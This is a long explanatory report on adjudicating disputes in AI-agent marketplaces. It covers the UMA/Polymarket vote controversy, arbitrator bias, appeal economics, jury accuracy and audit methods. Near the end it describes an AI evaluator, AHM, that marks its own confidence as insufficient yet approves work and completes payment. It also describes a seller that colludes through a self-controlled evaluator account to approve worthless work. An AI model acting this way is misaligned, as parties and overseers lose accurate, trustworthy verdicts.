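The best-known accusation of vote manipulation in this kind of system concerns UMA, Polymarket's settlement service. UMA lets anyone who has staked its tokens cast a sealed vote, with one vote per token, instead of drawing a jury. Disputes are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 among 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about 1%.

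In March 2025, people on Polymarket were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. They had traded about $7 million. Someone proposed the answer "yes" although no qualifying deal existed. Someone else disputed that answer, but UMA's voters upheld it. According to CoinDesk (2025), the market's estimated probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March.

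CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats a claim by the news service Wu Blockchain that one holder used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. If a simple majority decided the result, that holder would still have needed a third of the remaining votes, so other people must have voted "yes" too. A large bloc can still be decisive without controlling the vote.

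Accounts of who did it are hard to reconcile. Cryptonewz (2025) names a holder called BornTooLate.Eth, who owned just over 1.3 million tokens. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes, 1.3 million would be about 6.5%. The other 3.7 million or so may have been in other wallets, but Nechepurenko warns that a blockchain address doesn't reveal who owns it.

The motive is also uncertain. Cryptonewz reports that the biggest winner made just over $55,000, while BornTooLate.Eth's tokens would have cost more than $2 million. The holder had been collecting them for over a year. UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack, and those figures give the denial some support. But they don't rule out an attack, because someone who already owns the tokens can vote with them again and sell them later. The reports don't establish whether the large voter had bet on the result.

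Polymarket conceded that the market had settled "against the expectations of our users and our clarification". It refused refunds because it said this was not a "market failure", but promised to work with UMA to prevent this from happening again. The biggest loser lost about $73,000.

Liu and colleagues call the episode a security failure. Their main criticism is that UMA's vote is final, so nobody independent can correct a corrupted vote. UMA relies partly on the idea that corrupting the vote would lower its token's value. That loss isn't tied to what an attacker could gain from a particular market, and it doesn't compensate the people who lost their bets.

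UMA and Polymarket made several changes:

- In May 2025, UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications inside its voting app, so that every voter would see them. This would help if some voters had made an honest mistake in March.
- In August, UMA's token holders approved a new contract, which Poettcker (2025), in *UMIP-189*, had proposed. It lets Polymarket restrict who may propose an outcome.
- In September, Polymarket began limiting proposals on some markets to people with a good record. By November the list had 177 addresses, each with at least five proposals in six months and an accuracy of 95% or more.

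UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that disputes fell 68% and wrong proposals fell 59% in the first month. The comparison is only with the month before, so other changes may have contributed. But a large fall is plausible, since Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the disputes they studied were about answers proposed too early.

The new rule might have stopped the premature "yes" in March, but it wouldn't have changed the vote that upheld it, because UMA's token holders still have the final say. In June 2025 UMA published an article arguing that sealed votes prevent collusion. Sealed votes make it harder for separate voters to coordinate, but one person with a quarter of the votes can cast them all without coordinating with anyone.

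The amounts have grown since. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. It also reports that nine holders control half of UMA's voting power. Any one attacker could win much less than $345 million, just as the biggest winner in the $7 million market made $55,000. Still, a dispute over one word gives large voters plenty of room to favour their own bets, and it is hard for anyone else to prove that they did.

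The mineral case also shows why Schuh's ceiling should cover every open case. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes, a majority would be about 10 million tokens. At the price implied by Cryptonewz's figures for BornTooLate.Eth, that many would have cost more than $15 million, over twice the amount traded in the mineral market. Buying them to win one market would be a poor investment, but the same tokens carry votes in every other dispute before UMA.

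### When one side knows the arbitrators

An adjudicator who takes no bribes may still want to be hired again. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studies how this affects disputes between American investors and their financial advisers. It uses about 5,000 cases from 1998 to 2019, in which the median investor asked for $240,000. Nearly all brokerage contracts require such disputes to go to arbitration under FINRA, the industry's regulator.

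FINRA produces a random list of arbitrators for each seat. Under the rules in force for much of the period, the list had ten names and each side could strike four. The two sides then ranked the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking got the case. Arbitrators earn money only when the parties choose them.

Brokerage firms go to arbitration repeatedly and reportedly keep lists of arbitrators to strike out, while most investors are there for the first time. Arbitrators whose awards were below average were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those whose awards were above average. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, each would strike out those who favoured the other, leaving someone in the middle.

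An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount requested, or $33,600 on the median claim. To check whether friendlier arbitrators had simply been given weaker cases, the researchers compared names on the same list, where the case was identical, and found the same preference.

Other evidence also points to the firms' knowledge as the cause. Investors with specialist lawyers got arbitrators whose awards were about eight percentage points higher than those of arbitrators who heard investors without lawyers. When FINRA limited how many names each side could strike out, in 2007, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

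These comparisons show which arbitrators were more generous, but not what the right award was. Egan and colleagues therefore built a model to estimate what arbitrators would have awarded if they hadn't needed the parties to choose them. In the model, selecting arbitrators without asking either side raises the average award by $60,000. About 60% of the difference comes from firms striking out the more generous arbitrators. The other 40% comes from arbitrators leaning towards firms to get work, so even a well-informed investor faces a pool that already favours firms.

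The model also shows a limit to Becker and Stigler's advice, because doubling arbitrators' pay would reduce the average award by $45,000. Higher pay discourages corruption if adjudicators lose their jobs for being dishonest, but these arbitrators lose work by displeasing the firms, so higher pay gives them more reason to please the firms. Egan and colleagues suggest that a flat wage might reduce the bias.

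### A marketplace that appoints its own panel

Agent marketplaces have repeat players too. An agent that sells contact lists may be in hundreds of disputes a year, and its owner can easily use software to record how every adjudicator ruled. The coffee firm may have only one dispute. If the marketplace let the two sides strike out adjudicators' names, the seller would probably choose better.

Having the marketplace appoint the panel removes that advantage, but the marketplace has its own interests. Suppose it charges sellers a 5% commission. A seller with $200,000 in annual sales brings in $10,000 a year, while the coffee firm's order brings in $3. If the seller threatens to leave after losing a dispute, the marketplace has a strong reason to keep the seller happy.

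A marketplace could lead adjudicators to favour sellers without ordering them to, by offering more cases to adjudicators who draw no complaints from its large sellers. The adjudicators would soon notice. Pressure from large sellers could also influence the marketplace's choice of AI judge, since Claude Opus 4.8 ruled for the company more often than Opus 4.7 did in the Lemon cases. If the marketplace earned most of its money from a few large buyers, the bias would probably favour buyers instead.

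No study has measured this in an agent marketplace, but the securities cases suggest some precautions. The marketplace could appoint adjudicators for a fixed term, draw them at random for each case, and pay them the same whoever wins. It could also keep the staff who manage large sellers' accounts away from decisions about who joins or stays in the pool, because a random draw from a biased pool would still produce biased panels.

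If the marketplace published how often each adjudicator rules for sellers, a first-time buyer could see what a frequent seller already knows. In Egan and colleagues' model, competition between arbitrators reduces bias when both sides are well informed. But if the records carried names, bribers would know whom to approach, so the marketplace could publish each record under a code number and keep the name secret.

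## What do appeals correct, and where do they end?

An appeal sends a case to new adjudicators when one side contests the first ruling. Suppose the coffee seller loses because two of three jurors missed the message in which the buyer approved the sample list. On appeal, the seller can show that message to the new panel. An appeal can also undo a bribed ruling, as one did in Doges on Trial, so a briber has to budget for bribing a second, larger panel.

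Appeals can also make rulings more consistent. Suppose that 70% of the jurors in a pool would count a café with a house roast as a roaster. Two panels of three, hearing identical disputes, would reach opposite results 34% of the time, while two panels of 31 would do so only 2% of the time. A large panel nearly always follows the pool's majority view, even when that view is wrong. Under Stone's precedent rule, an appeal can also stop a mistake from spreading to later cases.

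### Losers know where the errors are

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) makes the main economic argument for appeals. The loser of a case often has a good idea whether the ruling was wrong. For example, a seller knows whether it really visited 500 Instagram pages or made up half the addresses. If wronged losers appeal more often than other losers, the second panel hears only a few cases but finds many of the errors. Shavell argues that this may be cheaper than improving every first decision.

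Suppose that in the invented marketplace, with its 100 human cases and $15 jurors, panels of three get 22 cases wrong and panels of seven would get 13 wrong. If 80% of the losers in wrongly decided cases appeal and 10% of the other losers do, there are 26 appeals, 18 of them justified.

| What the marketplace does | Extra cost | Net fall in wrong rulings | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats seven jurors in every case from the start | $6,000 | 9 | $667 |
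| Sends 26 random cases to a second panel of seven | $2,730 | 2 | Over $1,000 |
| Sends the 26 appeals to a second panel of seven | $2,730 | 15 | $182 |

Appeals are clearly the better option here, though $182 is still nine times the $20 at stake in each dispute. They would work less well if losers couldn't tell whether the ruling was wrong. In the coffee case, both sides may sincerely believe their own reading of "roaster", so whichever loses will feel wronged, and its decision to appeal is little evidence that the ruling was wrong.

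*A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (Schwartz, 2009), a reply first published in 1995, makes two objections. One is that Shavell treats the supply of first-level cases as fixed, although more accurate first rulings would also change which cases people bring. The $6,000 in the table might therefore buy more than nine corrections.

Schwartz also objects that Shavell treats judges as automatons. If judges know that most appeals are justified, they can reverse the first ruling without reading the file, and then losers with bad cases will start appealing too. In the example, a juror who always voted to reverse would be right in 18 of 26 appeals, or 69%. Shavell answered that procedural rules should require judges to ignore this inference, but Schwartz doubts that rational judges would obey. The objection is stronger against coherence payments than against courts,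 because those payments reward jurors for guessing the result, however they do it.

### When the fee is too low or too high

*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) gives an example of appeals that cost the loser too little. A reversal is worth $250,000. The appeal costs the appellant $40,000, the opponent $30,000 and the court $30,000. The appellant will appeal if the chance of winning is above 16%, but the appeal is worth its full $100,000 cost only if that chance is above 40%. A $60,000 fee would make the appellant take everyone's costs into account. According to Shavell, about three-quarters of American appeals fail, though we can't tell from that figure alone how many of the first rulings were right.

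A fee can also be too high, especially if a ruling matters to people outside the case. The coffee firm compares the fee with its own $60, but a ruling on house-roast cafés might guide hundreds of later orders. Shavell suggests paying successful appellants the difference between what a reversal is worth to them and what it is worth to everyone, but concedes that courts rarely have the information to set such payments.

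Schwartz points out that nobody can charge a higher fee for unjustified appeals, because nobody can identify them when they are filed. Refunding the fee to winners partly solves this, since most of the cost then falls on those who lose. But this works only if the second panel is usually right, and appellants must still pay the fee upfront. A small seller with a strong case may be unable to afford it, while a large seller can appeal every loss and hope that some opponents give up.

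*The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026) finds, in a model of litigation, that appeals do little to correct errors or discipline judges if parties are pessimistic enough about winning. The model also makes plaintiffs in civil cases more reluctant to appeal than defendants. If buyers who file claims behave like plaintiffs, more of the uncorrected errors will go against buyers. On Taobao, almost nobody appealed, so appeals can have corrected hardly any of the jury's mistakes.

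Shavell proposes screening out weak appeals with a cheap first look. In the example, suppose the higher court can spend $20,000 to find out whether an appeal has a 10% or a 90% chance of succeeding. It should then drop cases with less than a 23% chance, take a first look at those between 23% and 69%, and send stronger ones straight to a full appeal. Shavell would let the appellant choose between the two routes, because the appellant has the best early estimate of the chance of success. He found no legal system that offers both. A marketplace could try this by having one experienced adjudicator read the file before it pays for a panel of seven.

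### Appeals that nobody files

The possibility of an appeal can improve a ruling even if no one appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an adjudicator who prefers an award other than the correct one, *d*, and knows that either side can appeal at a cost *c*. A party appeals only if it would gain more than *c*. The adjudicator can therefore choose any award between *d* − *c* and *d* + *c* without prompting an appeal, and stays within that range to avoid a reversal.

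Suppose the fair result in the coffee case is a $20 refund. If an appeal costs each side $8 that it can't recover, an adjudicator who favours sellers can award the buyer as little as $12 without making an appeal worthwhile. If an appeal costs $25, the adjudicator can award nothing. With several levels of appeal, the uncorrected error can grow to the sum of the costs at every level.

In the simplest version of the model, nobody ever appeals, so a marketplace could promise to subsidise appeals fully and never pay for one. When adjudicators can't predict which rulings will provoke an appeal, some appeals do happen and the marketplace has to pay for them. The threat of appeal also works only if adjudicators care about being overruled, and a juror who hears one case for a flat $15 has little reason to. Kleros and Accord address this by making jurors' pay depend on the final ruling.

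### Three, seven, fifteen, thirty-one

Both systems more than double the panel with each appeal, from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and then 31, and Accord stops there. The cost rises almost as fast, which discourages people from pursuing a dispute to the final appeal unless a lot of money is at stake.

In Schuh's design for Accord, the appellant pays the new jurors' fees, deposits a bond of the same size and adds one juror's fee to a bounty pool. An appellant who changes the result, and whose result survives to the end, gets back the bond and collects the bounty, but not the jurors' fees. With a fee of 5 USDC per juror, the amounts are:

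| Appeal | New panel | Paid up front | Cost to an appellant who wins and collects the whole bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 jurors | 75 USDC | 30 USDC |
| Second | 15 jurors | 155 USDC | 65 USDC |
| Third | 31 jurors | 315 USDC | 140 USDC |

A successful appeal therefore still costs money. If the bond is returned even after a failed appeal, a first appeal with 60 USDC at stake makes money on average only if the chance of winning exceeds 57%. With 2,000 USDC at stake, a 2% chance is enough. Schuh also mentions that jurors share forfeited bonds, so some failed appeals may cost more. Either way, the same fees are too high for the coffee list and probably too low for the larger job.

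*Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes two ways to pay for an appeal. One charges the appellant for everything, so the winner of the first ruling pays nothing, but appellants don't recover their money even if they succeed. The other requires both sides to deposit the jurors' fees plus an extra stake. If only one side pays, it wins without a hearing. If both pay, the winning side gets its deposit back plus the losing side's extra stake, and the rest of the loser's deposit pays the jurors.

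The second arrangement would let a rich party win by outspending a poor one, so Kleros allows outsiders to fund either side for a share of the winnings. Suppose seven jurors cost $105, the loser of the first round must add a stake of $100, and the winner must add $50. An outsider who backs the first-round winner risks $155 to gain $100 and needs a 61% chance of success to break even. One who backs the first-round loser risks $205 to gain $50 and needs an 80% chance. Outside funding would therefore protect a poor party much better if it had won the first round than if it had wrongly lost. Setting the two stakes equal would reduce the difference.

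Because jurors' pay depends on the last ruling, a second appeal can turn a juror's gain into a loss. Suppose an Accord panel of three favours the buyer 2–1, and the seller appeals and wins 5–2. If the penalty is 200 USDC per juror, each of the five in the majority stands to get 7 USDC in fees and 80 USDC from the two dissenters. If a panel of 15 then sides with the buyer, the five lose 200 USDC each, and the two dissenters share that 1,000 USDC.

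### Are larger panels better?

The case for growing panels rests on a calculation named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Let *p* be the chance that a juror votes for the right answer, and suppose that jurors make mistakes independently. The chance that most of an odd panel of *N* jurors is right is

*P* = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*−*k*</sup>,

where *k* runs from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*, and C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *N*. For three jurors who are each right 70% of the time, this is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%.

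| Panel | Right if each juror is right 70% of the time | Right if each juror is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 jurors | 78% | 35% |
| 7 jurors | 87% | 29% |
| 15 jurors | 95% | 21% |
| 31 jurors | 99% | 13% |

When jurors are wrong more often than right, adding jurors makes the panel worse. Jurors could easily be wrong that often if the evidence is misleading or the subject needs skills that most of the pool lacks.

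Appeals in Kleros could make rulings less accurate, because a case that keeps going up moves from a specialised court to a "parent" court with more jurors, whose knowledge is broader but less specialised. Suppose each specialist is right 80% of the time and each generalist 60%. By majority vote, three specialists get 90% of cases right, seven generalists 71%, and even 31 generalists only 87%. Kleros seems aware of this risk. Under the policy of its highest court, the General Court, jurors who lack the skills for a case should uphold the lower ruling unless they see evidence of an attack. For disputes about, say, the quality of a translation into Korean, an appeal to that court therefore protects against bribery but does little to correct honest mistakes.

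Independence is the more doubtful assumption. All the jurors normally read the same file, and if it omits a decisive message, they can all reach the wrong decision. Suppose this happens in 20% of cases, and in the rest each juror is right 87.5% of the time. Each juror is then right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right in only 77% of cases, and no panel of any size can exceed 80%. Accord lets an appellant submit a new set of evidence with each appeal, which may help more than the extra votes.

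Shared AI tools have a similar effect. Suppose ten of 31 jurors submit the answer of the same language model, which is right 70% of the time, and the other 21 decide independently with the same accuracy. The panel is right 81% of the time, compared with 99% if all 31 jurors were independent, and is less accurate than a panel of seven independent jurors.

Even if every juror works alone, an appeal will correct fewer errors than the table shows, because the first panel's mistakes are mostly in difficult cases. Suppose jurors are right 90% of the time in half of the cases and 50% of the time in the other half, so that their average is still 70%. About 95% of the first panel's errors then come from the difficult half. A second panel of seven would be right half the time on those cases, so it would correct only 53% of the errors that reach it, instead of 87%.

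### One appeal, or a payment that stays open

Stone's draft allows only one appeal, which costs 1.5 times the original fee rate. It goes to five arbitrators from a different part of the pool, four of whom must agree. In the AI tier, the appeal panel also consists of AI arbitrators, so a buyer who thinks the first panel misread the brief cannot appeal to a human. If the models share mistakes, as Kota's did, the appeal may repeat the first panel's error.

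If each arbitrator is right 70% of the time, the four-vote rule blocks nearly half of justified appeals, just as it blocks deserved refunds. In the invented marketplace, the 26 appeals would add about nine correct rulings on net, compared with 15 under a simple majority of seven. A high threshold makes sense if first panels are very reliable, but Stone's draft gives no evidence that they are.

In De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's protocol, a ruling produces a provisional payment instruction, which the payment system can still reverse. The instruction becomes final once the evidence and the confidence are good enough, the checkers have resolved their conflicts, and the appeal period has ended. The parties set these conditions for each job, so a $60 list and a $40,000 machine part could have different appeal periods.

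### Waiting for the money

Stone's AI tier gives the loser 12 hours to appeal. A small firm that receives a ruling on Friday evening could lose its right to appeal before anyone opens the email on Saturday. The human tier allows 48 hours. That tier's limits add up to 18 days: 14 to dispute the delivery, one for the first ruling, two to appeal and one for the second panel. If the 21-day escrow hold starts at delivery, only three days remain for collecting evidence and replacing absent arbitrators.

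Accord allows 72 hours for each appeal, so its four-day example dispute would take around two weeks if it went through all four panels. A seller that needs the money from each job to pay for computing may have to accept a bad ruling or a poor settlement because it can't wait. The delay is mostly an inconvenience for a large seller. If 2% of its $1,000 daily sales end in a two-week dispute, it has about $280 tied up at any time.

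A provisional payment would help the seller, but it moves the risk to the buyer, who may win the appeal and find that the seller has spent the money or vanished. Someone has to guarantee the repayment, perhaps through the seller's stake or a marketplace fund. An ERC-8183 escrow can't pay provisionally, so a marketplace using it would have to finish every appeal before releasing the money.

Some buyers need the work more than a refund. A firm whose agent booked a hotel in Maine instead of Oregon still needs a room in Oregon that night, and an appeal would take too long to help. The marketplace could let such a buyer hire another seller immediately and have the panel decide only who pays.

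### The last word

The simplest way to end appeals is with a fixed last panel, such as Stone's five arbitrators or Accord's 31 jurors. Both sides then know how long the dispute can last and what it can cost, but any mistake by the last panel stands unless a court intervenes. The last panel is also more worth bribing than the others.

A chain can also end without a decision. Accord replaces a panel if the vote is tied or fewer than two-thirds of the jurors reveal their votes. After a set number of failed attempts (three by default), it refunds the fees and issues no ruling, and the escrow program's own rules determine who gets the money. If those rules refund the buyer, a buyer who controlled two of the three seats in every attempt could keep both jurors silent, forfeit 1,200 USDC in penalties and recover the 2,000 USDC price. Any fallback rule that favours one side gives that side a reason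 to block a decision. Dividing the money equally weakens this incentive, but the side with the weaker case would still prefer half the money to none.

Appeals in Kleros can end more drastically, by splitting the token system. If a case has already gone before a large enough panel in the General Court, another appeal triggers what Lesaege and colleagues call a forking vote. The system can then split into parallel versions, and users choose which to follow. This defends against someone who has bought most of the tokens. That person may control one version, but its tokens will be worth little if the users leave for another.

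Schuh rejects this and favours separate courts with separate stakes, so that capturing one doesn't capture the rest. A split also leaves a practical problem for escrow, because the coffee firm's $60 can go to only one side and the escrow still needs a rule for choosing which version's ruling to follow.

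## Who audits the adjudicators, and who can overrule them?

A marketplace can easily count how many rulings it overturns on appeal, and may be tempted to report that number as its error rate. In the invented marketplace, three-person panels get 22 of 100 cases wrong. How many of those errors come to light depends on who appeals, and that depends on the fee:

| | Cheap appeals | Expensive appeals |
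|---|---|---|
| Wronged losers who appeal | 80% | 10% |
| Other losers who appeal | 10% | 1% |
| Appeals | 26 | 3 |
| Reversals by a panel of seven | 17 | 2 |
| True error rate | 22% | 22% |

The marketplace could cut its reversals from 17 to two by raising the fee, without improving any first rulings. The success rate of appeals is also a poor guide to the accuracy of first rulings, because it is about two-thirds in both columns, three times the true error rate.

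Some bad rulings are never appealed. A seller who has bribed the panel can also pay the buyer to let the appeal deadline pass, and a buyer may never learn that the seller made up half the addresses it supplied. An audit can find such cases because the overseer picks rulings at random, whether or not anyone complained.

Besides the random audits mentioned earlier, Stone recommends watching for pairs of arbitrators whose rulings match too closely. The draft sets no sample size for the audits and no consequence for an arbitrator who fails one.

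### Deciding the same case again

The most direct way to audit a ruling is to give auditors the same evidence, without the ruling or the adjudicators' names, and have them decide the case themselves. If they knew the ruling, they might accept a doubtful one that they would not have reached on their own.

No agent marketplace has published the results of such an audit. The closest example with numbers is in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026). Three language models labelled whether AI agents had broken the rules in each recorded task, and the majority decided. Two people then independently labelled 30 random recordings from each of two sets and settled their differences by discussion. The models' majority agreed with them on 27 of the 30 customer-service tasks and 24 of the 30 office tasks. Because the samples are small, the true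 rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 74% to 97% for the customer-service tasks and from about 63% to 90% for the office tasks.

In the forum thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft, one review was neither blind nor independent, because the provider of a test job reviewed the verdict on its own work. The provider was ThoughtProof, a service that checks AI reasoning. The evaluator, AHM, scores the history of an agent's blockchain account. It gave ThoughtProof 58 points and a D and marked its own confidence as insufficient because the account had no past transactions, but it accepted the work. ThoughtProof later approved the verdict.

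The review checked whether the verdict followed from AHM's method and did not assess the quality of the work. According to the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft, AHM gave a provider the same score and grade on another test job but rejected the work. There may be a good reason for the difference, but an auditor who reads one ruling at a time won't see that it needs explaining.

### Planting cases with known answers

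The overseer can also invent disputes and mix them in with the real ones. For example, it could take a list of real roasters and replace half the email addresses with ones that don't exist. Any adjudicator who tests a few addresses will rule for the buyer.

Ten planted cases are enough to catch a juror who guesses at random. If the pass mark is nine, that juror passes about 1% of the time, while a juror who is right in 95% of such cases passes 91% of the time. At $15 a case, the test costs $150 per juror. Half the planted cases should favour the seller, or a juror who always votes for the buyer would pass.

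Planted cases work only when the answer is undisputed, so they detect laziness better than poor judgment. A juror could judge all ten correctly and still misread what a buyer meant by "roaster". Planted cases also can't reveal bribery unless the overseer offers the bribe, because no real party has money at stake.

### Adjudicators who vote together

If two jurors are each right with probability *q* and make their mistakes independently, they should agree in a share of cases equal to

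*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If two jurors decide independently and each is right 80% of the time, they should agree on about 68% of cases with two possible verdicts. Suppose they have agreed on 46 of 50 cases, or 92%. Chance would rarely produce such a gap.

Honest jurors agree more often on easy cases, so a pair's agreement score should be compared with those of other pairs hearing equally difficult cases. Jurors who consult the same language model will also agree too often without colluding, and coherence payments encourage everyone to agree. A high score is therefore a reason to read the pair's rulings, but it doesn't prove collusion. The comparison may also miss two jurors who cheat only when someone pays them.

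Small marketplaces lack the data for this test. A pool of 20 jurors has 190 possible pairs, and each panel of three includes only three of them. After the invented marketplace's 100 cases, an average pair would have sat together fewer than twice. Giving every pair 50 shared cases would take more than 3,000 disputes. Even then, a test that wrongly flags one honest pair in 20 would flag nine or ten pairs if every juror were honest.

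### Reading the reasons

An auditor can learn little from a vote without reasons. If the coffee panel votes for the buyer, nobody can tell whether the jurors considered the approved sample list or never opened the file. Stone requires arbitrators to give reasons, but the signed ruling contains only a hash of them, which doesn't make the text public.

The draft's sample code for verifying a ruling has a more basic gap. It checks one arbitrator's credential and signature but never counts the panel's votes. Payment software that followed it literally would accept a ruling that the other four arbitrators had opposed. An auditor needs every arbitrator's signed vote as well as the reasons.

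Written reasons can expose a careless adjudicator, as they did in a Canadian arbitration where the arbitrator had cited court decisions that didn't exist. Convincing reasons are weaker evidence that an adjudicator was careful, since a language model can write them.

### How many rulings must an audit cover?

If the true error rate is *e* and auditors check *n* random rulings, the standard error of the measured rate, its typical distance from the truth, is

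√(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*).

With an error rate of 10%:

| Rulings audited | Standard error | Rulings needed at a 5% audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 1,000 |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 4,000 |
| 900 | 1 point | 18,000 |

If an adjudicator gets 10% of rulings wrong, an audit of 50 rulings would usually find an error rate between 2% and 18%. Even if the audit found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

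Few adjudicators will ever decide 1,000 cases. If 20 jurors split the invented marketplace's 300 votes evenly, each casts 15, and a 5% audit covers less than one vote per juror on average. If that is a month's work, each juror would need more than five years to reach 50 audited votes.

A small marketplace can still measure its pool as a whole. If 22% of its 100 panel rulings were wrong and it audited 50 of them, the standard error would be about four percentage points, compared with almost six if the 50 came from a much larger set. But 50 second panels of seven would cost $5,250, more than the $4,500 it spent on the original hearings. It would do better to test individual jurors with planted cases and use second panels for a smaller sample. It could also audit split rulings more often than unanimous ones, as long as it corrected for the difference when calculating the overall error rate.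 Even a small audit may discourage bribery, since jurors can't know which rulings it will cover.

### Who audits the auditors?

Auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes make adjudicators look worse. If auditors err independently at a rate of *a*, they will disagree with the original ruling in a share of cases equal to

*d* = *e*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *e*).

If an adjudicator and an auditor each get 10% of yes-or-no rulings wrong, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of cases. The auditor will be wrong in half of those, so a marketplace that punished adjudicators for every disagreement would often punish them for correct rulings.

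If the marketplace knows *a*, perhaps from planted cases, it can recover the adjudicators' error rate as (*d* − *a*)/(1 − 2*a*). Otherwise, it can have two auditors decide the same cases separately. Suppose an adjudicator agrees with the first auditor 74% of the time and with the second 77% of the time, while the auditors agree with each other 86% of the time. If all three make independent mistakes, and are equally likely to make them whichever side deserves to win, the adjudicator's accuracy *q* satisfies

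(2*q* − 1)² = (2 × 0.74 − 1)(2 × 0.77 − 1)/(2 × 0.86 − 1) = 0.36.

This gives *q* = 80%. The same method gives 90% and 95% for the auditors, so the marketplace doesn't need an endless chain of auditors checking auditors.

The assumption of independence is hardest to defend in the cases that matter most. If the file omits the buyer's message about the sample list, all three may reach the same wrong answer, and the calculation will count that answer as correct. Some auditors should therefore be free to question the parties and ask for missing evidence. They should also come from outside the marketplace, which has an interest in a flattering result.

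### Removing or fining an adjudicator

The simplest penalty is to remove the arbitrator. In Stone's draft, every arbitrator holds a dated credential, and past rulings remain valid even if a registry later revokes that credential. This gives the parties certainty, but dismissing a corrupt arbitrator does nothing for the people already wronged. The draft details how much of the fee a losing party forfeits but sets no fine for an arbitrator.

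The margins of error make automatic dismissal risky. Suppose a marketplace dismisses anyone with at least eight errors in 50 audited rulings. It would wrongly dismiss about 12% of adjudicators whose true error rate is 10%, and keep 19% of those whose true rate is 20%. A high error count should prompt a closer review of the adjudicator's rulings before any dismissal.

Taking an adjudicator's stake requires even stronger evidence. A developer in the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft built a test registry in which evaluators staked tokens and could lose them for "provably wrong calls". The registry chose an evaluator for each job at random, with better odds for larger stakes. New evaluators had to wait at least a day before serving, which made disposable accounts less useful.

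Proving that a verdict was wrong is the hard part. A program can show that an evaluator approved a file with the wrong hash, but someone has to judge whether an evaluator was wrong about the cafés. A blameless evaluator could also lose its stake, because the registry penalised evaluators that let a job expire and gave them no way to decline a case. The developer asked whether to add an "abstain" option. AHM's operator objected that evaluators would use it to avoid hard work, and that the next evaluator might abstain too. The operator preferred that evaluators give a verdict and note their low confidence, and the developer agreed.

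This serves the parties poorly, because payment depends on the verdict, not the note. AHM wrote in its record of the test job that "acting on an INSUFFICIENT verdict is not defensible", yet its acceptance completed the job. An evaluator that can't judge a case should be able to pass it to a person without losing its stake.

The trial also showed that a random draw achieves little in a small pool. In April 2026 the registry had two eligible evaluators. In three test jobs one of them was the provider, so the draw could only select the other. The developer of the system described in Crapis and colleagues' thread later redeployed it without requiring a stake, while preparing for an outside security audit.

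A useful outcome was a standard record of each slash. The first version didn't identify the job, so a wronged party couldn't easily connect the penalty to its own case. The revised record includes the evaluator, the job, the amount and the reason.

### Paying the wronged party without reversing the ruling

Once an ERC-8183 escrow has paid out, no later ruling can make it pay again, so a wronged party needs another source of money. *ERC-8210*, a draft from 2026, proposes that the selling agent provide it by locking some of its own money against a particular job and naming who can claim it.

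If the coffee seller had locked $60 in the buyer's favour and the evaluator wrongly approved the list, the process would ideally run as follows:

1. The coffee firm files a claim with its evidence. It can file only one for each deposit.
2. A "claims resolver", separate from the evaluator, approves or rejects the claim and sets the amount.
3. Anyone can then trigger the payment from the seller's deposit.

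The seller keeps the $60 from the escrow and loses $60 from the deposit, so nobody has to undo the original ruling. But the first version of the draft wouldn't allow this claim, because it covers a dispute over an evaluator's decision only if the blockchain already records a formal challenge, and a job marked "completed" normally has none.

A commenter called Pablo pointed out that a seller could exploit this by creating a second account, using it as the evaluator and approving its own worthless work. The records would show a successful job. The draft's second version adds a type of claim for such collusion, based on outside evidence that the accounts aren't independent, such as money from the same source. By July 2026 the reference code included this claim type, although Ethereum's editors had not yet accepted the draft.

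A later critic in the *ERC-8210* thread doubted that better detection would be enough, because a patient cheat can let the accounts age and pass the money through other wallets. A more basic problem is that the original types of claim begin with an event that the buyer, seller or evaluator has to create, and colluding parties can choose not to create it. A random audit avoids this weakness if it draws from every completed job, including undisputed ones.

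The critic also noticed that a wronged seller may have nobody to claim against. If the buyer acts as the evaluator and rejects good work, the only deposit is the seller's own. Compensating the seller in that case would require a deposit from the buyer or the evaluator.

One proposal in the thread would require the first resolvers to publish their criteria, accept challenges and stake at least five times the largest claim they may decide. A stake of five times the claim would deter a resolver from taking a bribe equal to the claim only if the chance of getting caught exceeded one in five. A resolver would also have to tie up at least $10,000 to hear a $2,000 claim.

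Paying a slashed stake to the person who complains gives people a reason to invent complaints. The critic runs a settlement system that destroys slashed stakes, and concedes that nobody is then paid to look for misconduct. A compromise would pay victims their proven loss and destroy the rest. If the evaluator in the coffee case had staked $300, the firm would get back the $60 it lost, and the other $240 would be destroyed.

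A slash doesn't prove that the evaluator's verdict was wrong, either. In the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft, a developer working on ERC-8210 argued against paying claims automatically after a slash, because registries slash evaluators for different reasons. An evaluator slashed for missing a deadline, for example, may never have ruled on the work.

### Insuring the agent's conduct

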